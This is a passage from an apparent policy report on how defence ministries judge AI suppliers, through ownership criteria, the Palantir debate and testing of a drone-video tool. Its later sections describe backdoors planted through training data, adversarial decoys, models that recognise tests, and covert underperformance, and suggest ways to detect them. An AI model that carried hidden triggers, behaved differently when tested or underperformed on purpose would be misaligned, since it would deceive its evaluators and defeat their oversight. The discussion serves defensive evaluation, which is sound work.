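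The group also prefers "analytic" evidence, which evaluators can measure definitively, to "axiomatic" evidence, such as a procedure the company followed, which only indicates that a product may be trustworthy. By this standard, a shareholder's nationality is fairly weak evidence and a test of the delivered software is stronger. But a test, like Kaspersky's certificate, can't show what a government will order the company to do next year, so a ministry also needs to know who owns the company.

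Rosenzweig and Wittes admit that analytic evidence costs more and that the factors will often conflict, and they offer no formula for combining them. Their group thinks buyers can compare how trustworthy products are, but cannot determine conclusively whether any one product is trustworthy. A comparison helps a ministry choose between two bidders, but if only one company makes the product, the ministry still has to decide how much risk is too much.

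### The Canadian and Australian criteria

Canada's national cyber agency publishes the criteria that the federal government uses to review technology for its own networks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Supply chain integrity risk assessments* covers seven subjects:

1. Geopolitical context: where the company has its headquarters, research and factories, and whether the laws there require it to cooperate with intelligence services.
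2. Foreign ownership, control and influence: who holds shares, appoints directors or has financial leverage.
3. Business practices: links to entities under sanctions, court findings, corruption, and attempts to hide a change of identity.
4. Cyber maturity: whether the company meets international standards, protects data and can handle an incident.
5. Product vulnerability: how many flaws researchers have found in the product, and how severe they were.
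6. Exploitation: whether attackers have used those flaws.
7. Product sensitivity: what the product does, where it sits in the buyer's network, and what kind and volume of data it handles.

Product sensitivity depends on the buyer's plans, so the same product can get a different result in two offices of the same ministry.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, proposed a shorter list in late 2025. Its four points, described in The Strategist's *Building trust into tech*, are ownership, operational control, access and legal authority. For the drone-video tool, a ministry would find out who owns the integrator, who runs and updates the tool, who can access the ministry's video, and whose courts and ministers can give the company orders. ASPI combines the answers with tiers based on each system's sensitivity, so a vendor may be acceptable for one tier but not another.

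ASPI's test is whether the buyer can verify who has access, enforce its national rules and act decisively if the vendor breaks its obligations. If the buyer can't, ASPI would not trust the vendor, however good its record or price. ASPI also doesn't assume that a domestic company is safe. One of the article's two writers is the chief operating officer of SoftIron, a cloud provider with factories in the United States, Britain and Australia, according to Open Forum's *Building trust into technology*. Such a company would probably do well under these criteria. The criteria may still be good, but a ministry should set the thresholds itself.

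Since July 2025, anyone buying technology that handles official or classified Australian government information has had to follow the Department of Home Affairs' guidance on foreign ownership (Pollock, 2025, *Compliance with foreign ownership guidance now mandatory for fed gov tech procurement*). It starts with a questionnaire that the department expects officials to complete in 60 to 90 minutes using public sources. Officials first establish whether the vendor's ultimate owner comes from a country in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). If so, they turn to ordinary cybersecurity. Otherwise they consider, among other things, whether the owner's government could compel the company to hand over data and whether Australia has publicly blamed that country for a cyberattack.

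The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *FOCI Risk Assessment Guidance Appendix B* also includes questions about state shareholdings above 50 per cent, politically exposed people in senior posts, and privileges such as unusual state funding. The answers determine whether the vendor needs a full risk assessment.

The questionnaire takes ninety minutes, far less than the work behind a whitelist, but that is too short to untangle a chain of holding companies, and public sources may not reveal who actually controls the vendor. It also covers only one vendor at a time. To check the drone-video tool properly, an official would have to repeat it for the data vendor and the foundation model's developer, once the integrator had disclosed who they were.

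### One tool at two levels of sensitivity

Suppose a ministry's assessors apply the Canadian criteria to the drone-video tool and find the following. The integrator and the foundation model's developer are both headquartered in allied democracies. A non-allied government's fund holds 12 per cent of the integrator and appoints one of its nine directors. The data vendor refuses to name its owners. The integrator has good security certificates and an incident plan. Last year, researchers found a serious flaw in its update program. The integrator fixed the flaw in nine days, and there is no sign that attackers used it.

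The ministry is considering two uses for the tool. Instructors want it to find clips in old exercise footage, and an operational headquarters wants it to report vehicles in live video. The same companies are involved in both, but the findings about them do not matter equally for each use.

| | Exercise footage | Live operations |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Finds clips for instructors | Marks vehicles and drafts reports that officers may act on |
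| Location | One computer with no network connection | A classified network that takes updates from the integrator |
| Data | 200 hours of unclassified video a year | Classified video from every drone in the area |
| The fund's director | Record the link and check it every year | The fund gives up its seat, or the integrator keeps the director away from all defence work |
| The data vendor's hidden owners | Tolerable, since a missed lorry costs an instructor a few minutes | The vendor names its owners, or the integrator retrains the component on other images |
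| The flaw in the update program | Of little importance without a connection | Ministry staff test and install every update themselves |
| Verdict | Buy | Do not buy until the integrator has met all three conditions |

The criteria let the ministry buy the tool for the instructors now and give the integrator a list of changes to make before it can sell to the headquarters. A blacklist naming the integrator would have kept the tool out of the classroom as well, while a whitelist might have let it into the headquarters with the fund's director still in place.

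However, the Canadian agency sets no pass mark. Each organisation weighs the factors under its own risk rules, so another team could accept the director on the same findings, or reject the data vendor even for the exercise footage. Publishing the criteria makes such disagreements easier to follow but does not settle them. An allied ministry told only that a supplier was "approved" would not know how the findings had been weighed.

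An assessment can also go out of date when nothing has changed at the companies. The Canadian agency notes that a large volume of data can make a product more sensitive. Five years of exercise footage in one place may show an enemy how the army manoeuvres, even if no single clip is secret. The risk may also change if someone at the training school connects the computer to a network to save time. The Australian guidance treats every assessment as a snapshot and recommends reviewing it periodically or when circumstances change.

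### When the supplier comes from a friendly country

In Europe, the argument over these criteria in 2026 is about an American company, although people usually think of them as a way to deal with China or Russia. *In whose tech we trust* (Bassi, Gilding and colleagues, 2025) compared how five Indo-Pacific countries handle foreign technology. It concentrated on Chinese vendors but noted that China is not the only source of such risks.

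Palantir sells software that combines data from many sources. The US military has adopted its Maven Smart System as core software and used it in this year's war with Iran, and Ukraine has used it widely against Russia. NATO also uses Palantir's software, according to El Español's *Europa busca su propio Palantir para reducir la dependencia del software militar* (2026). *Armies, healthcare systems and intelligence services* (Grasso, 2026) reports that a team of journalists from 18 countries found, from dozens of public documents, that at least 11 European countries have contracts with the company. These multimillion-dollar contracts range from defence and intelligence to health care and customs. The real number may be higher, since the team worked from public documents.

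Palantir expects revenue of more than $8 billion this year, and Grasso calls Europe a drop in the ocean of its business. A European ministry that runs its headquarters on Palantir's software therefore has the weaker bargaining position, because it would suffer badly if the relationship ended, while the company would lose little revenue.

European governments worry that Washington could order an American company to stop serving them or to hand over their data. Levite observed in 2019 that governments were already disrupting supplies so often, through sanctions and other measures, that customers doubted whether companies could keep their promises. European governments also worry about the state of the alliance. The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters story from November 2026, describes how the Trump administration has put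 pressure on NATO while reducing the American military presence in Europe. That month Ukraine also reported significant disruptions to its access to SpaceX, the American satellite company. Whatever their cause, the disruptions affected the entire front line.

Some objections to Palantir have little to do with the risk of losing access to its software. Grasso mentions the company's ties to the White House, its founders' declarations that American interests come first, and accusations that the company was involved in serious human rights violations in the Palestinian territories, in Iran and in US immigration enforcement. A government might reject a supplier for such reasons even if the software were perfectly secure. If so, it should state those reasons rather than present the decision as a finding about supply-chain risk.

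### Plans for a European alternative

On 17 July 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, signed a declaration to develop a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence. It names Arcadia, a French military AI platform, as the starting point. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*, the two countries' intelligence agencies had already replaced Palantir with ChapsVision, a French company. By November, three governments had described their plans to Reuters or had let them become known:

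| Country | Plan | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| France | Build Arcadia with several suppliers | At least some contracts by the end of 2026; a version for use in the field by mid-2027 |
| Germany | Choose from a shortlist that leaves out Palantir | In use from 2027 |
| Netherlands | Replace the Palantir software it now uses, probably with a mix of Dutch and other European products | Within two years |

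European companies are competing for this business. Helsing, a German firm, unveiled its own military intelligence software in November, and El Español names Thales and Safran of France as would-be rivals. But some officials and officers told Reuters that nothing in Europe yet matches Palantir in scale or experience. NATO's top commander, an American general, said he had not yet found anything that could combine such varied data as flexibly.

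A person familiar with the German plans said that the shortlisted products would not equal Palantir's but should achieve about 80 per cent of what is needed within a year. How much the gap matters depends on what is missing. Germany gives up very little if the missing fifth consists of features that staff rarely open, but its soldiers could be worse off on the first day of a war if it includes the link between the drones and the artillery. A ministry that picks the weaker system accepts reduced capability every day. With the foreign system, it is worse off only if someone cuts it off, but it may then lose everything at the worst possible moment. The choice depends on how likely a cut-off is, and nobody in the debate has offered a serious estimate.

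Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has responded by accusing European officials of recklessness for turning away from American technology, as Oren (2026) reports in *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*. In August Karp told shareholders that without Palantir's products, European institutions "would have rampant terrorism and migration problems". Grasso also reports Karp's claim that the company stays in Europe only because its founders believe in its mission. These remarks are about how useful the software is, which many of the company's critics accept. They don't address what Palantir would do if Washington ordered it to stop. The remark about the founders may even make a cautious buyer more nervous, since founders can change their minds and a shareholder with a profit to protect has more reason to stay.

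Users of a European product might also still depend on American technology. Hogeveen (2026), in *The critical in critical technologies*, points out that modern systems consist of many layers, such as chips, cloud services and borrowed code, and that excluding a vendor addresses only the visible layer. A French platform might run on American chips and use an American foundation model. Hogeveen, who directs ASPI's work in Europe, thinks only a few economies can meaningfully pursue autonomy, and names the United States and China as the ones with the structural advantages to do so. He says that after Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, the most resilient systems were those best distributed across sites, not those under national control. He gives no figures, but it is plausible that spreading a system across several sites protects it from drone strikes better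 than national ownership does.

ASPI argues, in both The Strategist and Hogeveen's essay, that a buyer's ability to see and control what happens in a system matters more than the nationality of the company that built it. There are good reasons to agree. A ministry with good engineers can find out who is able to update a foreign product, run it on its own machines and notice when it starts to behave oddly, whereas a ministry without them can't tell what even a local supplier's product is doing. The Dutch will need this ability whichever product they choose, because a French or German platform is also foreign to them.

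But being able to evaluate a product does not give a government a replacement if another government withdraws it. A Dutch test team could quickly establish that Maven had stopped receiving updates, but could not restore them. Hogeveen makes an exception for command networks, identity systems and critical utilities, which he thinks require tight control and domestic alternatives. Palantir's military software is close to that category. So ASPI's view supports a European alternative for the headquarters, but gives much less reason to replace an American tool in the training school.

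### Whether the criteria are a blacklist under another name

A company can replace its directors but cannot change its home country, so a sceptic may say that a criterion based on the home state is just a more polite way to ban Chinese companies. Bassi and colleagues provide evidence for this, although they mostly approve of the practice. In 2018 and 2019, Japan added opaque security requirements to its procurement for the public sector and telecommunications, and Chinese vendors ended up outside all its mobile networks. India has a whitelist of trusted sources, and Singapore relies on technical standards. Bassi and colleagues observe that such measures can keep out vendors under foreign influence "without overt bans", and that the discretion has reduced political friction.

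Australia's questionnaire has the same problem in reverse, because its first question is whether the owner comes from a Five Eyes country. An American AI company therefore avoids the questions about state control that a French or Japanese one has to answer. The first question works as a small whitelist of countries, although the department notes that many others share Australia's values and interests and that users may want to extend the list. It also exempts the suppliers that Australia relies on for its defence, which are the most able to leave it without products it needs.

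Levite's partial reply is that governments may deny contracts to companies that break the core duties, but should spell out their criteria and not exclude vendors arbitrarily or discriminate against particular countries. He would also close as few sectors as possible to foreign suppliers. Another reply is that an assessment need not end in exclusion. Under the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Technology Vendor Review Framework*, the government considers ways to reduce a risk it finds unacceptable, and it starts from the view that most vendors under foreign influence pose no threat.

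These replies work well for a case like the integrator's, where the company can see that one director is the obstacle and remove him. They are less convincing for a company whose home government can give it secret orders. The company cannot prove that it would refuse, and changing its board would not help. If a ministry would never accept such a company in its most sensitive systems, it would be more honest to publish that rule, name the tier it applies to and give the legal reasons. This would ban a class of companies, but they could still sell elsewhere, and the ban would end if the law changed.

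The criteria must also apply to suppliers from friendly countries, and outsiders must be able to check that they do. ASPI recommends publishing the principles but keeping many individual decisions quiet, partly to avoid economic retaliation of the kind Australia suffered after it banned Chinese vendors from its 5G networks. Such retaliation does real harm, especially to smaller countries. But if nobody outside the ministry learns how it applied the rules, a rejected company cannot tell whether it was assessed fairly or put on an unwritten blacklist.

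### What a supplier's government can still order

A supplier can pass any ownership test and still be subject to the government of the country where it operates. Levite says governments can force such companies to comply, and Hogeveen says "no amount of corporate goodwill" can override a legal duty to cooperate with the state. Levite's examples include Chinese and Russian laws and a 2018 Australian law that many people read as allowing the government to demand access to encrypted communications.

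The Australian guidance is meant to separate acceptable orders from malicious ones. It builds on principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted for government access to personal data held by companies. An order should have a legal basis, a legitimate aim and independent approval. Officials should protect the information they obtain, and the public should be able to read the rules. There should also be impartial oversight and a way to seek redress. These tests distinguish a court-approved request in a criminal case from a phone call by an intelligence officer.

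These tests are less useful for judging the risk that supply will be cut off. Suppose the foundation model's home country passes and publishes a law restricting exports of advanced AI, gives its courts full powers of review, and then orders the developer to stop serving foreign armies. The order could pass every applicable test and still disable the drone-video tool in three allied ministries. Lawfulness is also hard to assess in advance, as the opposite rulings on Anthropic suggest.

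Levite's duty to warn foreign customers would help if a company were free to speak, but a government that wants to use a supplier for spying will probably order it to keep quiet. A ministry therefore has to limit what a foreign government could do through the supplier. It can keep the model on its own machines, install updates itself, keep the supplier's staff away from its own data, and negotiate exit terms before it depends on the product. If the tool runs on a stand-alone computer, the foreign government would have no direct way to switch it off, but the ministry would still lose the updates and have no remedy for drift. It can estimate beforehand how long the tool would remain useful by testing an old version on recent video.

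## Testing whether the system works

A supplier can have acceptable owners and keep all its promises, and still sell a tool that misses tanks. To find out how well the tool works, testers have to run it on material where they already know the right answers and count its mistakes. The count is more informative if the material resembles the intended use, if there is plenty of it, and if the supplier did not choose it. The result applies only to the version they tested.

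### Four stages of testing

The supplier's developers test the model first. They divide their examples into training data, from which the model learns, and test data, which they use to check whether it has learned enough. They can test it on a million pictures overnight, and they know the model better than anyone else. But they also use the test data to decide when to stop training and which version to keep, so the model usually scores a little higher on that data than it will on new pictures. They also choose the test pictures and the pass mark, and they want the model to pass so that the supplier can sell it.

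Partly for this reason, the UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive, JSP 936, requires a third set of examples, the verification data, which a separate team uses to check the finished model. Developers must keep all three sets apart. Where possible, the verification data should be collected separately, not taken from the same stock as the other two sets. Separate collection matters a great deal for the drone-video tool because two frames filmed a second apart are almost the same picture. If one is in the training set and the other in the verification set, the model can do well from memory. Even with a clean split, if all the video comes from one valley in summer, the separate team can confirm only that the tool works there in summer.

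The next step is a field trial, in which the ministry's own analysts use the tool with its own drones and radio links. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that it meets its users' needs. A ministry learns most about those needs from field trials. A tool may mark a vehicle in a tenth of a second in the laboratory, but in the field the picture may arrive late, or the analysts may turn the marks off because they clutter the screen. Field trials are expensive, so the samples are small, perhaps thirty vehicles in a week. They also differ from combat, because the drivers are soldiers who know that a drone is filming them, and nobody is shooting at the drone.

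The last stage is monitoring the system in service, where the enemy is real and the weather can't be chosen. Under JSP 936, staff must monitor whether the system is still being used in the conditions it was approved for, and whether it still performs acceptably. Checking the conditions is fairly easy, since the drone already records its height, position and time of day. Checking performance is harder because nobody has a correct list of the vehicles in the footage. Analysts can see the farm lorries the tool marked by mistake, but not the tanks it missed. To find what it missed, analysts can search 200 randomly chosen clips every month for every vehicle, without seeing the tool's marks, though this takes up their time, which is scarcest in a war.

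The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. Three respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

### Inside, at the edge of and outside the stated conditions

The sample assurance case for the drone-video tool covered daylight, temperate farmland and heights from 300 to 1,500 metres. These conditions are the tool's operational design domain. JSP 936 requires tests across the whole domain, at its boundaries and on realistic edge cases. Staff must also show that the AI behaves safely when given inputs from outside the domain.

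Testing inside the domain takes a lot of work because conditions combine. Four bands of height, three levels of light, four kinds of weather and four seasons make 192 combinations, and a tool that works in haze and in low sun may fail when both occur together. Testers cannot collect a large sample for every combination, so they should report how many examples each one got. An average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 vehicles in the sample case appeared in clear weather and the tool marked 873 of them, but it marked only 57 of the 100 that appeared in haze. The tool would still have marked 930 of the 1,000 vehicles overall, despite missing 43 of the 100 in haze.

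Testers try the system at the limits of the conditions the claim covers, to find the point where performance drops below the claim. They might fly at exactly 1,500 metres, film at dusk or park a vehicle half under a tree. Forces will often operate at these limits, since a crew that spots something interesting at dusk is unlikely to turn back because of a documented limit. If the tool already performs poorly at 1,400 metres, the ministry can lower the altitude limit before anyone relies on it.

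Outside the domain, testers no longer expect correct marks. When shown night video or snow, a safe tool warns the analyst or stops marking instead of continuing to draw boxes with high confidence. Many image models keep drawing them because developers train the models to choose among known categories, and few models reliably detect that a picture is unlike anything in their training data. Testers cannot try every condition outside the domain, so they have to choose those most likely to occur in service. They can use computer-generated video for rare conditions, but the directive advises care because an AI may respond to features of the picture that people do not notice. For example, a tool that handles simulated snow may be responding to the way the simulator draws it.

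### How many trials are enough

Suppose the tool occasionally freezes mid-flight and marks nothing until someone restarts it. Ministry staff run it on 299 flights and it never freezes. If the true failure rate is p per flight, the chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 per cent and 299 flights, that chance is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95 per cent. A tool that froze on at least 1 per cent of flights would therefore pass this test less than one time in twenty, so the buyer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

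To show with 95 per cent confidence that a drone's failure rate per flight is below p, a ministry needs ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) flights without a failure, which is roughly 3/p. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 299 flights, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 2,995. If the ministry has one test drone that makes six flights a day, the first test takes 50 days and the second about 16 months.

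The calculation assumes that the flights are independent of each other, that they resemble the flights the forces will make later, that the tool stays the same throughout, and that someone notices every failure. The independence assumption probably fails most often. If the tool freezes when its processor overheats, neither 299 nor 3,000 flights in one cool week would reveal the problem.

The ministry also has to set the rules before testing starts. A test that allows one failure needs 473 flights to support the same 1 per cent claim. If staff restart the count after every freeze until they get 299 clean flights in a row, they will eventually pass a bad tool. A freeze rate just under 1 per cent may also be too high, since a force that makes 5,000 flights a year could still see nearly 50 freezes.

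### Why most of the alarms can be false

A supplier may advertise that a later version of the tool catches 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly marks only 2 per cent of everything else. Suppose a drone films 10,000 objects, mostly cars, lorries and farm machinery, and 100 of them are military vehicles. The tool marks 95 of the 100, but it also marks 198 of the other 9,900 (2 per cent). The analyst gets 293 alarms, and about one in three is right.

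This assumes that each object counts once, however many frames it appears in, and that both rates are the same in service as in the test. Even then, the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common military vehicles are.

| Military vehicles among 10,000 objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 200 | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
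| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

The tool is the same in every row. A supplier that tests it on video where half the objects are military can truthfully report that 98 per cent of its marks are correct, but an analyst using it to watch a quiet area behind the front would find almost all of them wrong. A buyer should therefore ask for both rates and work out the share of correct marks for the places where its own forces operate.

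In the case with 100 military vehicles, improving the tool until it catches every one would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 32 to 34 per cent. Cutting the share of other objects it wrongly marks from 2 to 0.2 per cent would raise it to 83 per cent. Developers can usually reduce false alarms by making the tool more cautious, but it then misses more military vehicles. The right balance depends on the use. An instructor searching old footage loses a few seconds on each false alarm, whereas an officer who reads one in a drafted report might order a strike on a lorry. Analysts also adapt to a tool that is often wrong, and one who has dismissed 198 pieces of farm machinery may dismiss a tank as well. The field trial should therefore contain about as few military vehicles as analysts will see in service, even though this makes it slower and more tedious.

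### Testing against deliberate attack

An enemy will try to make the tool fail. JSP 936 requires security analyses to cover both conventional risks, such as data breaches, and attempts to mislead the AI, such as poisoned training data or inputs designed to produce a wrong answer. To test for misleading inputs, a ministry can have a team of its own people act as the enemy. They might try camouflage nets, decoys and painted patterns until the tool misses a tank or mistakes a haystack for one.

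The arithmetic of 299 trials does not apply to deliberate attacks, because an attacker does not pick cases at random. If one pattern in a million fools the tool, random testing will almost certainly miss it. But an enemy who finds it can paint it on every vehicle, raising the failure rate from nearly zero to nearly 100 per cent. So a useful report on an attack test states how long the attackers worked, what they had access to and what they achieved. If the model runs on board a drone, an enemy who recovers one after a crash may be able to copy the weights and try out patterns on them for months. A ministry should therefore give its test attackers the weights, even if the supplier would prefer them to test the system only from the outside.

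A failed attack is weaker evidence that a system is secure than it seems, because another team might have succeeded with more time or a better idea. When an attack succeeds, the supplier can fix the flaw it exposed, and the ministry can then check the fix.

### What an update does to earlier results

When the integrator retrains the tool, the 299 clean flights are evidence about a model the forces no longer use, and the new version strictly starts with none. Retraining can also remove abilities the old version had, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Under JSP 936, testers must check both new and existing behaviour after an update. Repeating old tests on a new version is called regression testing.

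Testers have to compare the two versions vehicle by vehicle, because the totals don't show which vehicles each one missed. Suppose the old version marked 930 of the 1,000 test vehicles and the new one marks 940. The new version may have marked 40 that the old one missed, and missed 30 that the old one marked. If most of those 30 are missile launchers, the new version is worse despite its higher total. Testers have to group these losses by type and condition. They also need some new video each time, because developers who have seen the results of the old test may have tuned the model to it.

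A ministry can keep some of the earlier evidence if it knows exactly what changed. If the integrator replaces only the language model that drafts reports, and the digital fingerprint of the vehicle-marking component is unchanged, the earlier test results for that component are still valid, but the two components need new tests together. An unchanged model also needs new tests on a new processor or operating system, since JSP 936 treats these as substantive changes too. The supplier of a cloud service may change the model without the ministry noticing, so the ministry might be holding a test report on a version that no longer exists.

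CSIS proposes that contracts separate routine retraining from material changes, such as a new operating area, so that not every update requires full testing. This distinction is sensible, but even routine retraining on new data can make a model worse at tasks it used to handle well, so the shorter process for routine updates should include regression tests, as full testing does.

### Britain's AI Model Arena

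Britain now tests some suppliers' models before it decides which ones to pursue. The Defence AI Centre, part of the Ministry of Defence, runs the AI Model Arena with Advai, a British company that tests AI, and the government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund. The Arena grew out of work for the Royal Navy in which the ministry first independently tested several suppliers' models side by side, according to the ministry's *Launching the AI Model Arena* (November 2025). The law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* reports that the Arena went live in March 2026.

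*The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025) describes the process from Advai's side. The company and the military customer design tests for one use, such as detecting objects or retrieving information. Suppliers submit trained models through a common software interface, and every model goes through the same tests. The ministry lists four measures: performance, reliability, robustness and security. Advai defines reliability as consistent behaviour in normal conditions, robustness as consistent behaviour in edge conditions, and security as consistent behaviour under attack. A dashboard ranks the models, and suppliers receive feedback they can use to improve them.

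The ministry expects the Arena to assess up to 100 models at once. Fawcett says it can assess up to 20 times as many models as a traditional pilot project, in half the time and at lower cost, but gives no data for the comparison, and Advai earns money from the platform. The basic idea is still good, because when all the models take the same test, a small company can win on the quality of its model, even against a large company with an excellent sales team.

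In September 2026 the ministry opened an Arena competition for software that detects military objects, for use on autonomous drones that operate over land as part of a swarm. The UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, the tender notice, sets out three stages:

1. From 16 September to 11 October, suppliers' models take a first test on a set dataset.
2. From 14 to 30 October, the remaining suppliers work with military users and on increasingly representative data. The ministry then evaluates them.
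3. From early 2027, the chosen suppliers develop their models quickly and show that they are suitable for further joint work.

The ministry plans to use feedback from live exercises, which should bring the tests closer to field conditions than a fixed set of pictures would. The notice contains no pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell how good a model has to be.

A high rank in the Arena is partly luck. Suppose 100 models would each mark 90 per cent of vehicles in the long run, and each is tested on 500 vehicles. If their errors are unrelated, the best of them will score about 93 per cent by chance. In practice, models tend to fail on the same difficult pictures, which reduces the effect, but the ministry should still retest the leaders on new video before it relies on their scores. A similar problem arises if suppliers can use feedback to improve their models and then retake the same tests.

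The ministry presents the Arena as a way to select promising models for fuller testing before deployment. In the same announcement, it promises that the Arena will ultimately give "the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time, which would make the fuller testing unnecessary. The first description is more believable, because models submitted through a common interface are not yet running on the ministry's drones or being used by its analysts.

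CSIS approves of the Arena's realistic and hostile test conditions but says it lacks permanent status, a published forward plan that suppliers could prepare for, and a defined process for using its results in assurance after delivery. Without that process, the ministry might measure a model carefully in the Arena and then monitor it in service against a different baseline, or none. CSIS also recommends protected funding, more uses and secure facilities for classified tests. Hogan Lovells points out that a test before deployment cannot establish what will happen once several groups rely on a tool and it moves closer to operational decisions. For example, an army could buy software to sort video clips and, a year later, be using it to help choose targets without anyone having tested it for that purpose.

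### American test capacity in 2025 and 2026

Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons. The office oversees the tests that the army, navy and air force carry out, and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. About 20 of the 126 were already vacant, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

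By January 2026 the office was back up to 45 posts, but they were unevenly spread. GAO figures show the cyber assessment programme had 9 of its original 10 posts, while the land warfare team had 5 of 19. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that one of the two directorates the office abolished had handled emerging technologies.

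GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the cuts reduced the office's capacity. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes to watch, often in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the department had stopped its contract with the institute that manages the data. The office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year but 173 in 2025, partly because some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. The gap in oversight may be more important for programmes on a route designed to get new equipment into service quickly. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programmes, and its staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid tests required by law.

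GAO found a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though it did not identify a faulty system that had done so. Hegseth has defended the trade-off: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His argument has some merit, because soldiers can die waiting for a weapon that is still in testing. It is stronger for software than for missiles, because developers can correct software after delivery. But it holds only if someone monitors the software in service and finds the faults that need correcting.

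The Pentagon is also short of people for this. By February 2026 it had reported 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division responsible for making sure AI is safe and trustworthy had filled 3 of its 10 posts that month, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI, because operators learn from good testing what a system can and cannot do.

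The rules for testing also need work. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for test policy, including that programmes involve testers in planning and test in repeated rounds. GAO records that the department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and disagreed with one. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), two Democratic members of Congress say that the department had acted on none of the recommendations by 12 August. They also report that all of the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July.

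As a result, allied ministries that buy American systems have less independent evidence, regardless of their arrangements for accepting American tests. The Pentagon's AI office has also become harder to follow. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that after a rebranding ordered by President Trump, experts urged the Pentagon to publish as much about the office as it used to.

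### Where proof can replace testing

For some conventional code, a ministry can get stronger evidence than tests on a sample of cases. In formal verification, engineers state a property of a program mathematically and prove it, and a separate program checks every step of the proof. For example, an enemy might take over the computer by feeding the tool a malformed video file that makes its unpacking code write outside its own area of memory. Testers can try millions of malformed files, but a proof can show that no file up to a stated size will cause such a write.

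Proofs of this kind used to be too expensive for most products. Engineers spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system. AI models can now write such proofs, which should make verification cheaper. The buyer does not have to trust the model, because the checker will reject a faulty proof.

The buyer does have to read the statement being proved. For example, the integrator might prove that its video unpacker cannot crash with a memory error on any file up to 100 megabytes, as long as it runs as a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time. The proof would not cover a version that runs several threads at once or accepts larger files. Proofs also rest on assumptions about the chip and the tools that turn source code into a running program.

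A proof could rule out the kind of flaw found last year in the integrator's update program. The integrator could prove that the program never installs a file without a valid digital signature, and the ministry could then drop most of its tests for that fault. The ministry would still need to worry about someone stealing the signing key.

Nobody can yet give a similar proof that the tool recognises vehicles correctly. Engineers would first have to define, in terms of pixels, every picture that contains a military vehicle, and they use machine learning because they cannot do that. They can prove narrower things, for instance that a tiny change to the pixels of one particular picture will not change the model's answer. But such a proof covers only pictures almost identical to that one, and for large models it takes an enormous amount of computation. Even if the integrator proved that its software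 loads the right weights, performs the right calculations and never crashes, the tool might still mistake a tank for a barn.

### Behaviour that may not appear in a test

Suppose someone at the data vendor planted a backdoor by adding pictures to the training set that taught the tool to ignore any vehicle with a certain symbol on its roof. If no vehicle in the test video has the symbol, the backdoor won't affect the score, and testers will learn no more about it from 2,995 clean trials than from 299. They can search for likely triggers, but there are far too many possible symbols, colours and patterns to try them all. Retraining the model on trusted images may weaken a backdoor without removing it, and testers would have trouble telling whether it was gone.

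The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that some large language models recognise when they are being tested. Such a model may behave better in the test than it would in service, so good results are weaker evidence than they used to be. This matters for the component that drafts reports but hardly at all for the one that marks vehicles, which cannot reason about its situation. The ministry can make its tests harder to recognise by using recorded work from real headquarters, with the usual clutter and spelling mistakes. It can also compare the reports drafted in the test with a sample of those drafted later in service.

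A model may also do worse work on some kinds of task without disclosing it, as OpenAI found with one of its own models in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). That finding does not concern military work, and a model that drafts reports for an army may not behave the same way. But such poor work is easy to mistake for a lack of ability. To check for it, the ministry could give the model pairs of equally difficult tasks, such as summarising the same movement of vehicles once as a flood evacuation and once as an enemy advance, and have analysts grade the results without knowing which was which. If the military summaries are consistently worse, the test won't show why, so the testers would need to ask the developer what the model was trained on and what it was trained to refuse.

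## Seeing how a system was made

Testers may never trigger a backdoor, so a ministry that worries about one has to examine how the developers built the system. This can also explain why a tool misses tanks in snow, or why a language model drafts worse reports on some subjects than on others. The ministry can read the supplier's documentation, inspect the code, model weights and training records itself, or rely on an independent evaluator to inspect them and report back.

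### Documents, inspection and outside evaluators

Documents are the easiest evidence to obtain. Suppose the integrator states that it trained the vehicle-marking component of the drone-video tool on 400,000 images from eleven countries. The ministry can hold the company to that statement later, and an official may notice a gap in the data, such as that none of the eleven countries gets much snow. But the ministry has to trust that the statement is true and omits nothing important.

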